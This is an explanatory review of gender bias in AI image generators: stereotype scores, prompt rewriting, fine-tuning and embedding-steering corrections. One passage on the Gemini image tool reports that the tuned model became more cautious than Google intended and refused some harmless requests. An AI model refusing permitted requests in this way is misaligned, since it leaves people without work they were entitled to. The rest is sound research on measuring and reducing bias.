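Three crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each person as masculine, feminine or impossible to identify. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 to 0.92 out of 1. The question-answering model BLIP also agreed closely with the human labels for people pictured alone (0.90), but hardly beat chance on pairs (0.06). The FairFace software reached 0.89 on pairs, so later studies could probably use it in place of human raters.

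### DALL-E 3 alone and in pairs

Wan and Chang ran the test on DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's main image generator. The table gives their stereotype scores and the overall share of men those scores imply.

| Test | Male-stereotyped roles | Female-stereotyped roles | Overall score | Men, all roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, one person | −30.00 | 50.00 | 10.00 | 30% |
| Occupations, pairs | 49.74 | 45.00 | 47.38 | 51% |
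| Power, one person | −27.78 | 37.04 | 4.62 | 34% |
| Power, pairs | 20.38 | 17.60 | 18.98 | 51% |

When people were pictured in pairs, all forty jobs had scores above zero. Sheriffs, movers, mechanics and secretaries scored highest, at 75, which means 35 of the 40 pictures for each job showed the stereotyped gender. Writers and accountants were close to even, and were women in 21 of 40 pictures for each job. CEOs were men in 28 of the 40 paired pictures, but in only one of the three pictures of a CEO alone.

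Wan and Chang summarise the result as occupational bias in over 74% of images. The share of images in which both people fit their stereotypes must be lower, because women filled only 72.5% of the female-stereotyped roles. Based on the scores, that share is between 47% and 72.5%. Little can be inferred about diversity within images, since anywhere from 47% to 98% of them could have shown one man and one woman.

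The result for power is weaker than the one for occupations. The score rose by about 14 points, but with 216 pictures in each condition, a difference that size could be due to chance.

### Why the score for male-stereotyped jobs rose so much

A score of −30 means that DALL-E 3 drew women in 65% of the pictures of people in male-stereotyped jobs. All three construction workers and all three physicians it drew were women. Wan and Chang call such pictures anti-stereotypical. But the model also drew women in 75% of the pictures for female-stereotyped jobs, so it drew mostly women for both groups of jobs.

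When a second person was in the picture, men's overall share rose from 30% to 51%, and the model sorted men and women more strongly by job. Men held 75% of the male-stereotyped jobs and 27.5% of the female-stereotyped ones. If only the overall share had changed, those figures would have been about 56% and 46%.

About half of the 40-point rise in men's share of male-stereotyped jobs comes from the larger number of men, and the other half from stronger sorting. In female-stereotyped jobs, the two changes nearly cancel out, so women's share fell only from 75% to 72.5%. Most of men's rise in high-ranking roles comes from the larger number of men.

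Wan and Chang do not establish what causes either change. One possible cause is prompt rewriting. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT rewrites a user's prompt before passing it to the image model, and OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe a more diverse range of people. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, posted what appear to be the instructions. These require ChatGPT to state a gender for each person and to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender. The AI news site The Decoder published much the same text.

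If a prompt includes a sheriff and a nurse, the rewriter can satisfy those rules by making one a man and the other a woman, but it has only a general instruction to avoid bias when assigning the genders. If that is what happened, some of the stereotyping in the pairs came from a language model's choice of words, and the image model drew what the rewritten prompt described. Wan and Chang's scores combine both steps, but researchers could check the rewriting directly because, according to the forum thread, OpenAI's programming interface returns the rewritten prompt along with the picture.

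### Limits of the paired test

The scores are for one model from 2023. Wan and Chang also tried Stable Diffusion 2, but it failed to draw most of the pairs. They used one English template for each kind of prompt and counted only men and women.

The scores for people shown alone are based on few pictures. For occupations, the three rounds of 40 pictures gave overall scores of 20, −5 and 15. Even so, the rise to 47 is much larger than chance would explain.

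A more serious gap is that every pair combined a male-stereotyped role with a female-stereotyped one. Without pictures of two male-stereotyped roles, such as a sheriff and a carpenter, it is unclear whether the contrast between the jobs strengthens the stereotype or whether adding any second person has the same effect. Such pictures would also show whether DALL-E 3 tends to draw one man and one woman, since it would then draw a woman in one of the two roles.

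### Groups of people in the same role

OpenAI's own tests of groups seem to give more favourable results. In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with 4o image generation, which is part of the language model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two systems on prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI generated 20 pictures per prompt and labelled them automatically.

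| Prompts | Model | Men | Women | Average entropy | Prompts that produced both genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL-E 3 | 86% | 14% | 0.17 | 35% |
| Individuals | 4o image generation | 79% | 21% | 0.27 | 46% |
| Groups | DALL-E 3 | 61% | 35% | 0.82 | 95% |
| Groups | 4o image generation | 56% | 44% | 0.95 | 100% |

(The shares for DALL-E 3's groups add up to only 96%, although OpenAI states that it scaled all its figures to total 100%.)

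Individual prompts were more one-sided than the overall figure of 79% men. A single set of pictures with 79% men has an entropy of 0.74. The average was only 0.27 because OpenAI calculates entropy separately for each prompt, and more than half of the prompts gave the same gender in all 20 pictures.

The last column is not very informative for groups. Twenty pictures of three construction workers show 60 people, and the prompt counts as producing both genders even if only one of them is a woman. None of these figures measures diversity within an image, either. Ten pictures of three men and ten of three women would have an entropy of 1 and count as producing both genders, even though every picture shows only one.

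Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, found a similar difference between individuals and groups in newer models. They took 25 prompts from the lecture topics of university software engineering courses, such as a software engineer debugging a project or an agile team at a company. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 each made ten pictures per prompt, and two people labelled everyone in them.

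If we add up the counts from Entezami and colleagues, women were 7% of the people GPT Image 2 drew alone and 46% of those it drew in groups. For Imagen 4, women's share rose only from 16% to 20%. Men's share fell further, from 76% to 64%, but mostly because the share of people whose gender the raters could not assign was higher in groups. Entezami and colleagues describe both models as more balanced in groups, which is fair for GPT Image 2 but generous for Imagen 4.

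In this comparison, the number of people also varies with the subject of the picture. Prompts about debugging and databases produced almost only pictures of people working alone, while prompts about teamwork, management and workplace culture produced the groups. GPT Image 2 drew both individuals and groups for just two kinds of prompt. For prompts about using AI, all ten people drawn alone were men, while 17 of the 39 people in groups were women. For prompts about individual programming, all 64 people drawn alone were men, and the few groups had eight men, no women and four people whom the raters did not label as either. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the model depicts teamwork, regardless of the number of people.

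About 24% of computer science students in the US are women. Compared with that share, GPT Image 2 shows too few women in pictures of one person and too many in pictures of groups. Imagen 4's groups are close to the real share.

### Balanced groups and stereotyped pairs

In all these comparisons, despite their different methods, the overall share of men moves toward one half when a picture has more people in it.

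| Study | Model | Men, one person | Men, several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and Chang, occupations | DALL-E 3 | 30% | 51% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | DALL-E 3 | 86% | 61% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 4o image generation | 79% | 56% |
| Entezami and colleagues | GPT Image 2 | 93% | 52% |
| Entezami and colleagues | Imagen 4 | 76% | 64% |

The genders must depend in some way on the request being for a group. If a model generated each person's gender independently, with a 79% chance of a man each time, groups would also be 79% men on average. Rewritten prompts could cause this dependence, and so could training photographs in which teams are more mixed than lone workers, but none of the three studies tests either explanation.

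Wan and Chang's pairs had a high stereotype score even though they were split almost evenly between men and women. Men were 51% of the people in them, but they held 75% of the male-stereotyped jobs and 27.5% of the female-stereotyped ones.

If OpenAI's group prompts resemble its published example of three construction workers, they could not reveal such sorting, because everyone in the picture has the same job. The software engineering pictures may well include leaders and juniors, but Entezami and colleagues did not record who had which role.

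Stereotypes can also show up in the gender mix of pictured groups. Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025), in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, asked DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 for "a group of" people in one occupation. They used 50 jobs in science and technology and 20 in education and social work, generated one picture per prompt, and labelled the gender of the people pictured themselves. With English prompts, men made up 72% of the people in DALL-E 3's science and technology groups and 40% in its education and social work groups. For FLUX.1, the shares were 74% and 36%.

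If the prompts had been split evenly between the two kinds of job, DALL-E 3 would have averaged 56% men, which happens to equal OpenAI's figure for 4o image generation. Entropy would also differ little between the two kinds of job, at about 0.86 for 72% men and 0.97 for 40%, averaging 0.91. OpenAI's group figures of 0.82 and 0.95 are therefore consistent with a clear gender gap between occupations.

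Böckling and colleagues also tried a German form that names both genders, such as "Geologen und Geologinnen" (male and female geologists). This did not guarantee equal numbers of men and women. For science and technology jobs, 63% of the people in DALL-E 3's images were still men, compared with 53% for FLUX.1.

In examples from Sambandham and Schön, groups of two to four people who shared a role remained homogeneous, or nearly so, unless the researchers steered each person separately. They used an openly available model, so the more balanced groups from commercial systems may partly reflect how companies such as OpenAI set up those systems.

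### Conflicting figures for DALL-E 3

About 30% of Wan and Chang's single-person pictures from DALL-E 3 showed men, compared with 86% of OpenAI's. The gap is too wide to be chance, even though Wan and Chang's sample had only 120 pictures.

OpenAI's own statements also differ. In 2023, the company wrote that DALL-E 3 by default tended to overrepresent people who looked white, female and young. It had confirmed this in images made by early users, who presumably asked for pictures of many things besides doctors and construction workers.

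Outside studies also disagree. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, a DALL-E model drew all 100 hospital chief executives and 86.5% of hospital leaders overall as men. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, DALL-E 3 drew more women as critical care doctors than Midjourney or Stable Diffusion did. The occupation audits by Klassert and colleagues and in *The Digital Mirror* reached opposite results for DALL-E 3.

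The choice of jobs explains only part of this. Half of Wan and Chang's jobs were female-stereotyped, which would lower the share of men, but even in the male-stereotyped half they counted only 35% men. OpenAI has published only a few example prompts, so nobody can rerun its test exactly.

Prompt rewriting seems the most likely cause of the rest. Once the rewriter has turned "a sheriff" into "a female sheriff", the prompt largely settles the gender in the image, so a small change to the rewriter's instructions could change the count a lot. Those instructions varied. According to OpenAI's 2023 card, ChatGPT and the programming interface sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results, and the forum users posted two versions of the rules. OpenAI may also have changed the instructions between February 2024, when Wan and Chang first released their results, and March 2025, when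 OpenAI published its comparison.

The disagreement most affects Wan and Chang's finding that the score for male-stereotyped jobs rises from −30 in single-person pictures to 49.74 in pairs. If their single-person pictures had shown 86% men, as OpenAI's did, the score would have started at 44 or higher and risen little or not at all. The paired scores do not depend on the single-person pictures, so the finding that men and women are sorted by job holds either way.

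In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would use entropy and the share of prompts producing both genders as key metrics of its progress. Its later reports on image models, the *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), give no gender figures. Both focus on whether the models produce pictures that break OpenAI's content rules, such as sexual or violent images. Entezami and colleagues' results for GPT Image 2 therefore cannot be compared with an official count.

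## Experiments that change the prompt or retrain the model

The simplest correction for a gender skew is to put the gender in the prompt. Before each picture, a program can choose at random between "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". Fair Diffusion (2023) does roughly this whenever it recognises an occupation in the prompt. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method fails for occupations nobody listed in advance. Many later systems use a language model because it can rewrite any prompt. The main alternative is to retrain the generator until it produces a more even gender mix from the original prompt. Unlike steering, neither approach alters the model's internal vectors while it runs.

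### Rewriting prompts with a language model

The best-known case of changing the prompt is ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts for DALL-E 3. OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The scores are only meaningful for comparing these set-ups. Tuning the rewriter's system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's text, raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Sending the result through a second language model raised it to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because a second pass would have made the system slower and more complex. Early versions rewrote too much, sometimes adding people to scenes that had none.

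DALL-E 3's images reflect the effects of both its prompt rewriter and its image generator. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) separated the two effects by running the same generators with and without rewriting. Four language models each analysed 41 prompts for likely biases and wrote new versions, usually a different one for each of four pictures. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the 14 prompts about jobs.

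| Who wrote the prompt | Men | Job prompts that left out one gender |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 61.0% | 12 of 14 |
| ChatGPT | 53.4% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude | 55.9% | 0 of 14 |
| Mistral | 50.9% | 2 of 14 |
| Llama | 54.1% | 7 of 14 |

If a generator chose each person's gender by coin toss, about two of the 14 prompts would produce only men or only women, and three of the rewriters did as well as that. With Llama, half of the jobs still came out all male or all female, although its overall share of men was just as good. The better rewriters described visible features of a particular person, while the weaker ones tended to add the word "diverse", which means little in a picture of one person.

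The rewriters also chose different gender mixes for different occupations. For doctors, most of them specified two men and two women, but for soldiers they specified at most one woman. Peinl finds this sensible because few soldiers are women, but a language model chose between an even split and something closer to the workforce without telling the user. The rewriters missed some biases too. None accounted for "an emotional person" producing mostly images of women, so they varied the emotion, age and ethnicity but did little about gender.

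Rewriting prompts can also overshoot. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL-E 3 favoured women and produced only women for "a data scientist". They suggest that OpenAI's changes to the prompts were responsible. Adding instructions can also change a picture's layout. When *DebiasPI* (2025) gave DALL-E 3 lists of races, or of races and genders, to choose from, 93 of 200 pictures had two panels, showing a person before and after career success. In some, the person's race or gender differed between the panels.

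Rewriting the prompt with the language model also took about 20 seconds per request on the hardware at Peinl's university. This more than doubled the waiting time for a fast generator and increased it by 57% for FLUX.1.

### A language model inside the generator

Some newer generators, such as Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, use a language model as the text encoder. The language model passes vectors instead of words to the image network, so the user never sees a rewritten prompt. But the language model still has a system prompt, which typically includes an instruction to fill in details such as colours and positions.

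*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gender bias enters at this point. The researchers ran 1,024 prompts through eight generators, with ten pictures per prompt, and scored the results from 0 (evenly spread over the categories) to 1 (all in one category). The four generators with language models produced more skewed results than the four without, at every level of prompt detail. This comparison can't establish that the language models caused the difference, because the generators also differ in size and training data.

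Removing the system prompt is a more direct test. Park and colleagues had the language models turn their vectors back into words to see what the vectors contained. Neutral job titles often came back with gendered words attached when the default system prompt was present, and much less often without it. The demographic attributes in this text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. For gender, that would be weak evidence of a link, because two unrelated sources that each show 75% men would agree 62.5% of the time by chance.

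The pictures themselves barely changed:

| System prompt | Gender score, Qwen-Image | Gender score, SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.925 | 0.906 |
| None | 0.917 | 0.916 |
| Written for each prompt (FairPro) | 0.816 | 0.771 |

Park and colleagues conclude that system prompts carry demographic assumptions into the generated images. But their gender scores suggest that the default system prompt contributes very little to the skew, and that most of it comes from elsewhere in the model.

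FairPro, Park and colleagues' correction, has the generator's language model identify stereotypes a prompt might trigger, then write a new system prompt that calls for variety in whatever the user left open. The language model encodes the original prompt under this new system prompt. This adds 5% to the running time of Qwen-Image and 23% to that of SANA1.5. The remaining skew is large. With two gender categories, a score of 0.77 would mean that nearly nine in ten pictures showed the same gender, but Park and colleagues used three categories, so the conversion is approximate.

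Park and colleagues also tried simpler corrections on the neutral job prompts, and averaged the scores for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Adding the same fairness instruction to every prompt made both generators slightly worse (from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA1.5). Rewriting the user's prompt did almost nothing, which seems to contradict Peinl. The likely reason is that the rewriter didn't specify a gender. In their example, it changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", whereas Peinl's better rewriters named a gender for each picture.

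### Asking for fairness in a sentence

A user can also add a general appeal to fairness to the prompt. Wan and Chang adapted one that Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2022 and added it to their prompts for pairs of people in contrasting roles. For a sheriff and a nurse, the added text is "if all individuals can be a sheriff or a nurse irrespective of their gender".

| Pairs drawn by DALL-E 3 | Stereotype score without the sentence | With the sentence |
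|---|---|---|
| Five most biased jobs for each gender | 92.00 | 26.00 |
| High-ranking and low-ranking roles | 18.98 | −11.12 |

For the most biased jobs, the share of people whose gender fitted the stereotype fell from 96% to 63%. Part of that fall may have occurred because jobs picked for their extreme scores tend to score lower when tested again, but chance could hardly explain a fall that large.

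The stereotype reversed in the test of rank. Only 44% of people now fitted it, so women were more common in high-ranking roles than in low-ranking ones. Wan and Chang call this overshooting and warn that such sentences are hard to control. The sentence clearly had an effect, but the reversal is less certain. If this run had 216 pictures, like the original, the margin of error would be roughly 9 to 13 points, and the true score could be close to zero.

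The sentence does not specify how many men or women to draw, so its effect depends on how the system interprets it. In a test by Shen and colleagues, a similar sentence reduced the deviation ratio only from 0.67 to 0.56 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a CLIP text encoder and no rewriter. The rewriter in DALL-E 3 may have treated the sentence as an instruction and assigned genders accordingly, which would explain the much larger effect there.

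### FairCritic

Wan and Chang's own method, FairCritic, looks at the pictures before deciding on a correction. It works in four steps:

1. DALL-E 3 draws several pictures from the same prompt.
2. A language model that can read images, GPT-4 with vision, examines them together and judges whether they show a bias. It needs several pictures because a single male CEO is not evidence of a skew.
3. If the critic finds a bias, it writes suggestions, such as more "role diversity".
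4. The program adds these suggestions to the prompt, and DALL-E 3 draws new pictures.

The program could repeat this cycle until the critic identified no more problems, but Wan and Chang allowed at most one round of feedback to save computation.

| Test on pairs | Male-stereotyped roles | Female-stereotyped roles | Overall | Overall before FairCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | −1.38 | 5.38 | 2.00 | 47.38 |
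| Power | −1.96 | 11.40 | 5.09 | 18.98 |

The result for occupations is strong, since the scores for both groups of roles are near zero. But it does not show that FairCritic beats the fairness sentence, because the sentence's score of 26 covers only the ten most biased jobs, while FairCritic's score of 2 covers all forty. The power scores, 5.09 and −11.12, can be compared, but chance could produce a gap of that size.

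The scores also do not measure within-image diversity. Wan and Chang tested FairCritic only on DALL-E 3, and they did not compare it with the obvious alternative, a program that picks each person's gender by coin toss and writes it into the prompt. That program should also score about zero, without generating a first set of images or running a critic.

### Pictures that should not vary

A correction that adds variety to every picture will also add it where it is inaccurate. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reported complaints that Gemini misrepresented the race of historical figures. Widely shared examples included pictures of Black people as German soldiers in the Second World War.

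The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people in response to requests such as one for football players. According to Raghavan, this tuning failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range", so the model overcompensated in some cases. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

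The complaints were mainly about race, but the same mistake is possible with gender. Raghavan does not say whether Google did the tuning through the prompt or through training, so the episode is a warning about overcorrection in general rather than prompt rewriting specifically.

Peinl included prompts from this controversy in the rewriting experiment. The language models handled most of them correctly, but Mistral made three of the four kings of England female, and ChatGPT asked for a female pope. Long, specific prompts caused more trouble. Mistral turned one detailed request for a soldier into four female soldiers. Peinl suggests telling the rewriter to leave already detailed prompts alone.

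OpenAI later built a test for this kind of error. It uses prompts whose subjects should look much the same every time, such as "The founding fathers", and measures how often the people in the pictures have the expected attributes. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation 97%. A generator with no correction for diversity could get full marks, so the score should be read alongside a measure of variety. 4o image generation also produced more variety, with higher gender entropy than DALL-E 3 in its pictures of individuals. But OpenAI gives only an overall score, so readers can't tell how many errors involved gender, and it did not report the test in its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 or ChatGPT Images 2.5.

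### Fine-tuning for fairness

Fine-tuning means retraining a finished model on a narrower task. In 2025, OpenAI planned to do something similar for 4o image generation by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training. Shen and colleagues published a more controlled method in 2023 and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Ordinary training compares a generator's output with one training picture at a time, so it gives no direct control over the mix of men and women. Shen and colleagues instead defined a loss, the number that training tries to reduce, for a whole batch of pictures:

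1. The model draws 24 pictures from one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a carpenter, a person".
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each face is male.
3. The program draws 24 genders at random from the target distribution, for example half men and half women. It assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change overall.
4. It averages over all possible draws, which gives the probability that each picture should be male or female. If one gender reaches 80%, it becomes that picture's target. Otherwise the picture gets no target.
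5. The loss rises with the distance between the classifier's estimate and the target.

Suppose the batch has 20 men and four women and the goal is an even split. The ten most male-looking pictures then get the target "male", the ten least male-looking get "female", and the four in between get none. The ten with the target "female" are the four women and six of the men, so training pushes those six men towards looking female and changes the other men little.

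The full loss has two more terms:

L = L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face

L_align is the gender loss from the steps above. L_img keeps each picture similar to the one the original model generates from the same random numbers, and L_face keeps the faces close to photographs of real faces. The two λ values set the weights of L_img and L_face.

Reducing this loss is harder than it looks. The training program has to calculate how a small change in the model's weights would affect the finished picture, but each of the roughly 20 denoising steps feeds into the next. The exact calculation multiplies the effects of many steps together, and the result becomes huge and erratic. In a trial run with the exact calculation, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the input to each step as fixed and add up only the direct effects:

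change in picture ≈ −Σ ∂ε_t/∂θ

Here ε_t is the network's noise estimate at step t, and θ denotes the weights. This is no longer the true gradient, but it reduced the loss.

### Results and costs of fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. For gender, their bias measure is the same as the deviation ratio.

| Test prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
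|---|---|---|
| New occupations, tuned for gender | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| New occupations, tuned for gender and race | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Occupations in captions from the web | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Two people with the same job | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Three people with the same job | 0.42 | 0.16 |

A ratio of 0.67 means that about 84% of the pictures for a typical job show the same gender, and 0.23 means about 62%. With 60 pictures per job, even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.10, so the improvement is slightly better than it looks. The correction is weaker for web captions, which are less like the training prompts. The figures for pictures of two and three people count all the faces together, so they measure the overall balance and not whether each picture is mixed. Shen and colleagues did not test people in different roles.

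The target can be an uneven split. In another experiment, they set a target of 25% older people in every occupation and got 24.8%, while keeping gender and race balanced. The same loss could be used to match workforce figures, though they did not try this for gender. Correcting one attribute can also shift another. Tuning for race alone raised the gender ratio from 0.67 to 0.74.

Tuning the text encoder gave a ratio of 0.23, and tuning the denoising network gave 0.22. Tuning both gave the best ratio, 0.17, but changing the denoising network damaged skin texture and taught the model to produce faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people would see as the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing only the text encoder or the prompt. Training five vectors, which the program places in front of every prompt, gave 0.24 without changing any of the model's weights.

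The tuning took about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and the model generated about 240,000 images in that time. Once tuned, the model needs no extra language model to generate an image, whereas using one to rewrite prompts adds time to every request. But only someone with access to the weights can retrain a model, which rules out users of most commercial services.

Later methods try to make this more efficient or more automatic. *LightFair* (2025) also corrects the text encoder and reduces the gender bias of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.43. Shen and colleagues achieved nearly the same drop, 0.44, though the tests may differ, so LightFair's main advance is probably efficiency. Users can change its target distribution with a single setting. *AutoDebias* (2025) first detects which biases a model has, so nobody has to list them. It then uses CLIP to score the pictures and rewards the model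 for producing attributes it had underrepresented. It alternates this with ordinary training so that the model keeps its other abilities.

It is still unclear how well such corrections work beyond occupations. Shen and colleagues extended their training to sports, where the ratio fell only from 0.56 to 0.37, and this broader training seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features. In their prompt search, Plitsis and colleagues also found gender skew in prompts about activities, places and objects. Details such as the word "pink" or a person reading made the generator more likely to produce women, so a test limited to occupations would miss some of the skew.

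## Experiments that steer the whole picture from inside the model

A program can also leave the prompt unchanged and add the gender to the model's internal vectors. The simplest vector to change is the one the text encoder produces from the prompt. Other experiments change the random noise the picture starts from, or the vectors the denoising network computes as it generates the picture.

### Embedding Arithmetic step by step

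In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön build a steering vector for "female" out of ordinary prompts:

1. CLIP encodes "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor".
2. The program subtracts the first vector from the second. The difference is what the word "female" adds to this prompt.
3. It repeats this for nine other occupations and averages the ten differences.
4. When a user asks for "a photo of a nurse", the program encodes that prompt and adds the average difference, multiplied by the steering strength α.
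5. The image network draws the picture from the changed vector. It also receives the T5 encoding of the prompt, which stays as it was and names no gender.

With E for the text encoder and k for the ten occupations:

v_female = (1/10) Σ [E(a photo of a female k) − E(a photo of a k)]

The program does the subtraction and averaging once and stores the resulting 14 vectors in a table: two for gender, four for race and eight for combinations such as "black female". Steering a picture then takes one lookup and one addition.

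The averaging is needed because a vector from a single occupation can fail on similar ones. With a vector taken only from "mechanic", 96% of carpenters were still men, and with one taken only from "childcare worker", 85% of flight attendants were still women. Small sets that mixed male-dominated and female-dominated occupations were enough to balance the genders. Sambandham and Schön chose ten occupations because the larger set more consistently kept the people recognisable as carpenters or flight attendants.

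### Why the direction has to be random

Like Li and colleagues, Sambandham and Schön draw "male" or "female" at random for each picture, and this draw is what produces the balance. If the male vector succeeds in a share m of its pictures and the female vector in a share f, then

share of men = ½ · m + ½ · (1 − f)

When both vectors always work, half the people are men, however skewed the model was before. For nurses, whom FLUX draws as women anyway, f is close to 1 and the share of men is about m/2, so any remaining imbalance reflects how often the male vector failed. The draw can also follow another target, such as choosing "male" for 13% of nurse pictures to match the US nursing workforce.

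Without a random draw to decide which pictures to steer, a method can turn a skew toward women into a skew toward men. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) steered SDXL away from a list of words such as "woman", "makeup" and "apron" in every picture of a nurse. Two people labelled 200 pictures made with the steering and 200 made without it. The share of women was 99.5% without steering and 13% with it. Steering a random half of the pictures would have made the share about 56%. The share of elderly nurses also rose from 2% to 33.5%, possibly because the word list included "young female".

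Embedding Arithmetic makes one draw for the whole picture, so it tends to give everyone in a group the same gender.

### What the vectors look like

Sambandham and Schön also used the vectors to study how CLIP represents gender. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The cosine between the male and female vectors was positive, whereas it would be near −1 if male and female were two ends of one scale. They suggest that both vectors contain something general, such as the presence of a human subject.

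Some algebra shows what a positive value implies. Any two vectors of length 1 can be written as

v_male = s + g and v_female = s − g

where s is the part they share, g is the part that separates them, and the two parts are at right angles. The cosine then equals |s|² − |g|², so it is positive only if the shared part is the larger one. Adding the female vector therefore moves the prompt more in the shared direction than in the one that distinguishes women from men. Subtracting the male vector would not have the same effect as adding the female one, so the method needs a vector for each. Subtracting "male doctor" from "female doctor" would cancel the shared part, much as the older work on word vectors did with "he" and "she".

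The sum of a race vector and a gender vector, such as "white" and "female", points in almost the same direction as the vector computed directly from the combined phrase, "white female". The cosine between the two was above 0.87 for every combination, which means an angle of less than 30 degrees. For most combinations, the two vectors also produced a person of the intended race and gender at rates within 3% of each other, but 100 pictures per condition are too few to detect a difference that small.

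Sambandham and Schön raised α from 0 to 5 to find out how much steering a prompt needs. Carpenters changed from men to women at about 0.75, and nurses changed from women to men at about 1.5. They also asked three question-answering models whether the person in each picture was a carpenter or a nurse, and averaged the probability of "yes". This coherence score stayed steady while the gender changed, but fell sharply above an α of 3, where the pictures no longer showed the occupation.

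### Comparison with DebiasVL and Concept Algebra

Sambandham and Schön compared their method with two older ones that also need no retraining. The first, DebiasVL, comes from Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. It tries to make the prompt neutral instead of pushing it toward one gender. The method takes n pairs of encoded prompts, such as "a photo of a male doctor" (z_i) and "a photo of a female doctor" (z_j). It then looks for a vector z that stays close to the user's encoded prompt z₀ but is about equally similar to both members of each pair:

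minimise |z − z₀|² + (λ/n) Σ (z·z_i − z·z_j)²

The solution is a fixed matrix that shrinks the parts of z₀ lying along the male-female differences, and a larger λ shrinks them more. The method makes no random draw, so the gender still depends on the starting noise and on any default the denoising network has. Chuang and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 20 occupations that they had not used to compute the matrix. The gender discrepancy, as judged by human raters, fell modestly, from 0.472 to 0.372. This measure is the distance from an even split times √2, so the split moved from roughly 83:17 to 76:24.

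Concept Algebra, by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, works on the output of the denoising network. At each step the network estimates the noise for "a man" and for "a woman", and the difference between the estimates gives the gender direction at that point. The program then replaces the gender part of the estimate for the user's prompt:

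new estimate = (I − P) · ε(a nurse) + P · ε(a man)

P projects onto the gender direction and I leaves a vector unchanged. The method is slow because the network has to make at least three estimates per step instead of one. It also assumes that the visible signs of gender do not depend on what else is in the picture. Wang and colleagues give deer as a counterexample, since male deer have antlers and men do not, and their edit failed on deer.

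The table gives gender entropy for 100 pictures per occupation, where 1 is an even split and 0 means everyone has the same gender. Embedding Arithmetic used an α of 1.25 throughout.

| Model | Method | Firefighter | Mechanic | Flight attendant | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Dev | None | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | DebiasVL | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | Concept Algebra | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
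| FLUX.1-Dev | Embedding Arithmetic, gender | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | Embedding Arithmetic, gender and race | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | None | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | DebiasVL | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Concept Algebra | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Embedding Arithmetic, gender | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
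| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Embedding Arithmetic, gender and race | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

On FLUX, the gender vectors brought three of the four occupations to an almost even split. For nurses, the entropy of 0.95 corresponds to about 37% men, so the male vector worked about three times in four.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 was harder to steer toward men. Its pictures of flight attendants had an entropy of 0.39, which means about 8% showed men, so the male vector worked in only about one in six of the pictures it was applied to. Concept Algebra did better on this occupation. A higher α might have helped, since nurses needed an α of about 1.5 to change gender even on FLUX, but Sambandham and Schön used the same α for every occupation and both models.

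With DebiasVL applied, every nurse FLUX generated was still a woman. This suggests that removing gender from the CLIP vector is not enough when the rest of the model has a strong default, and that a debiasing method has to push against that default.

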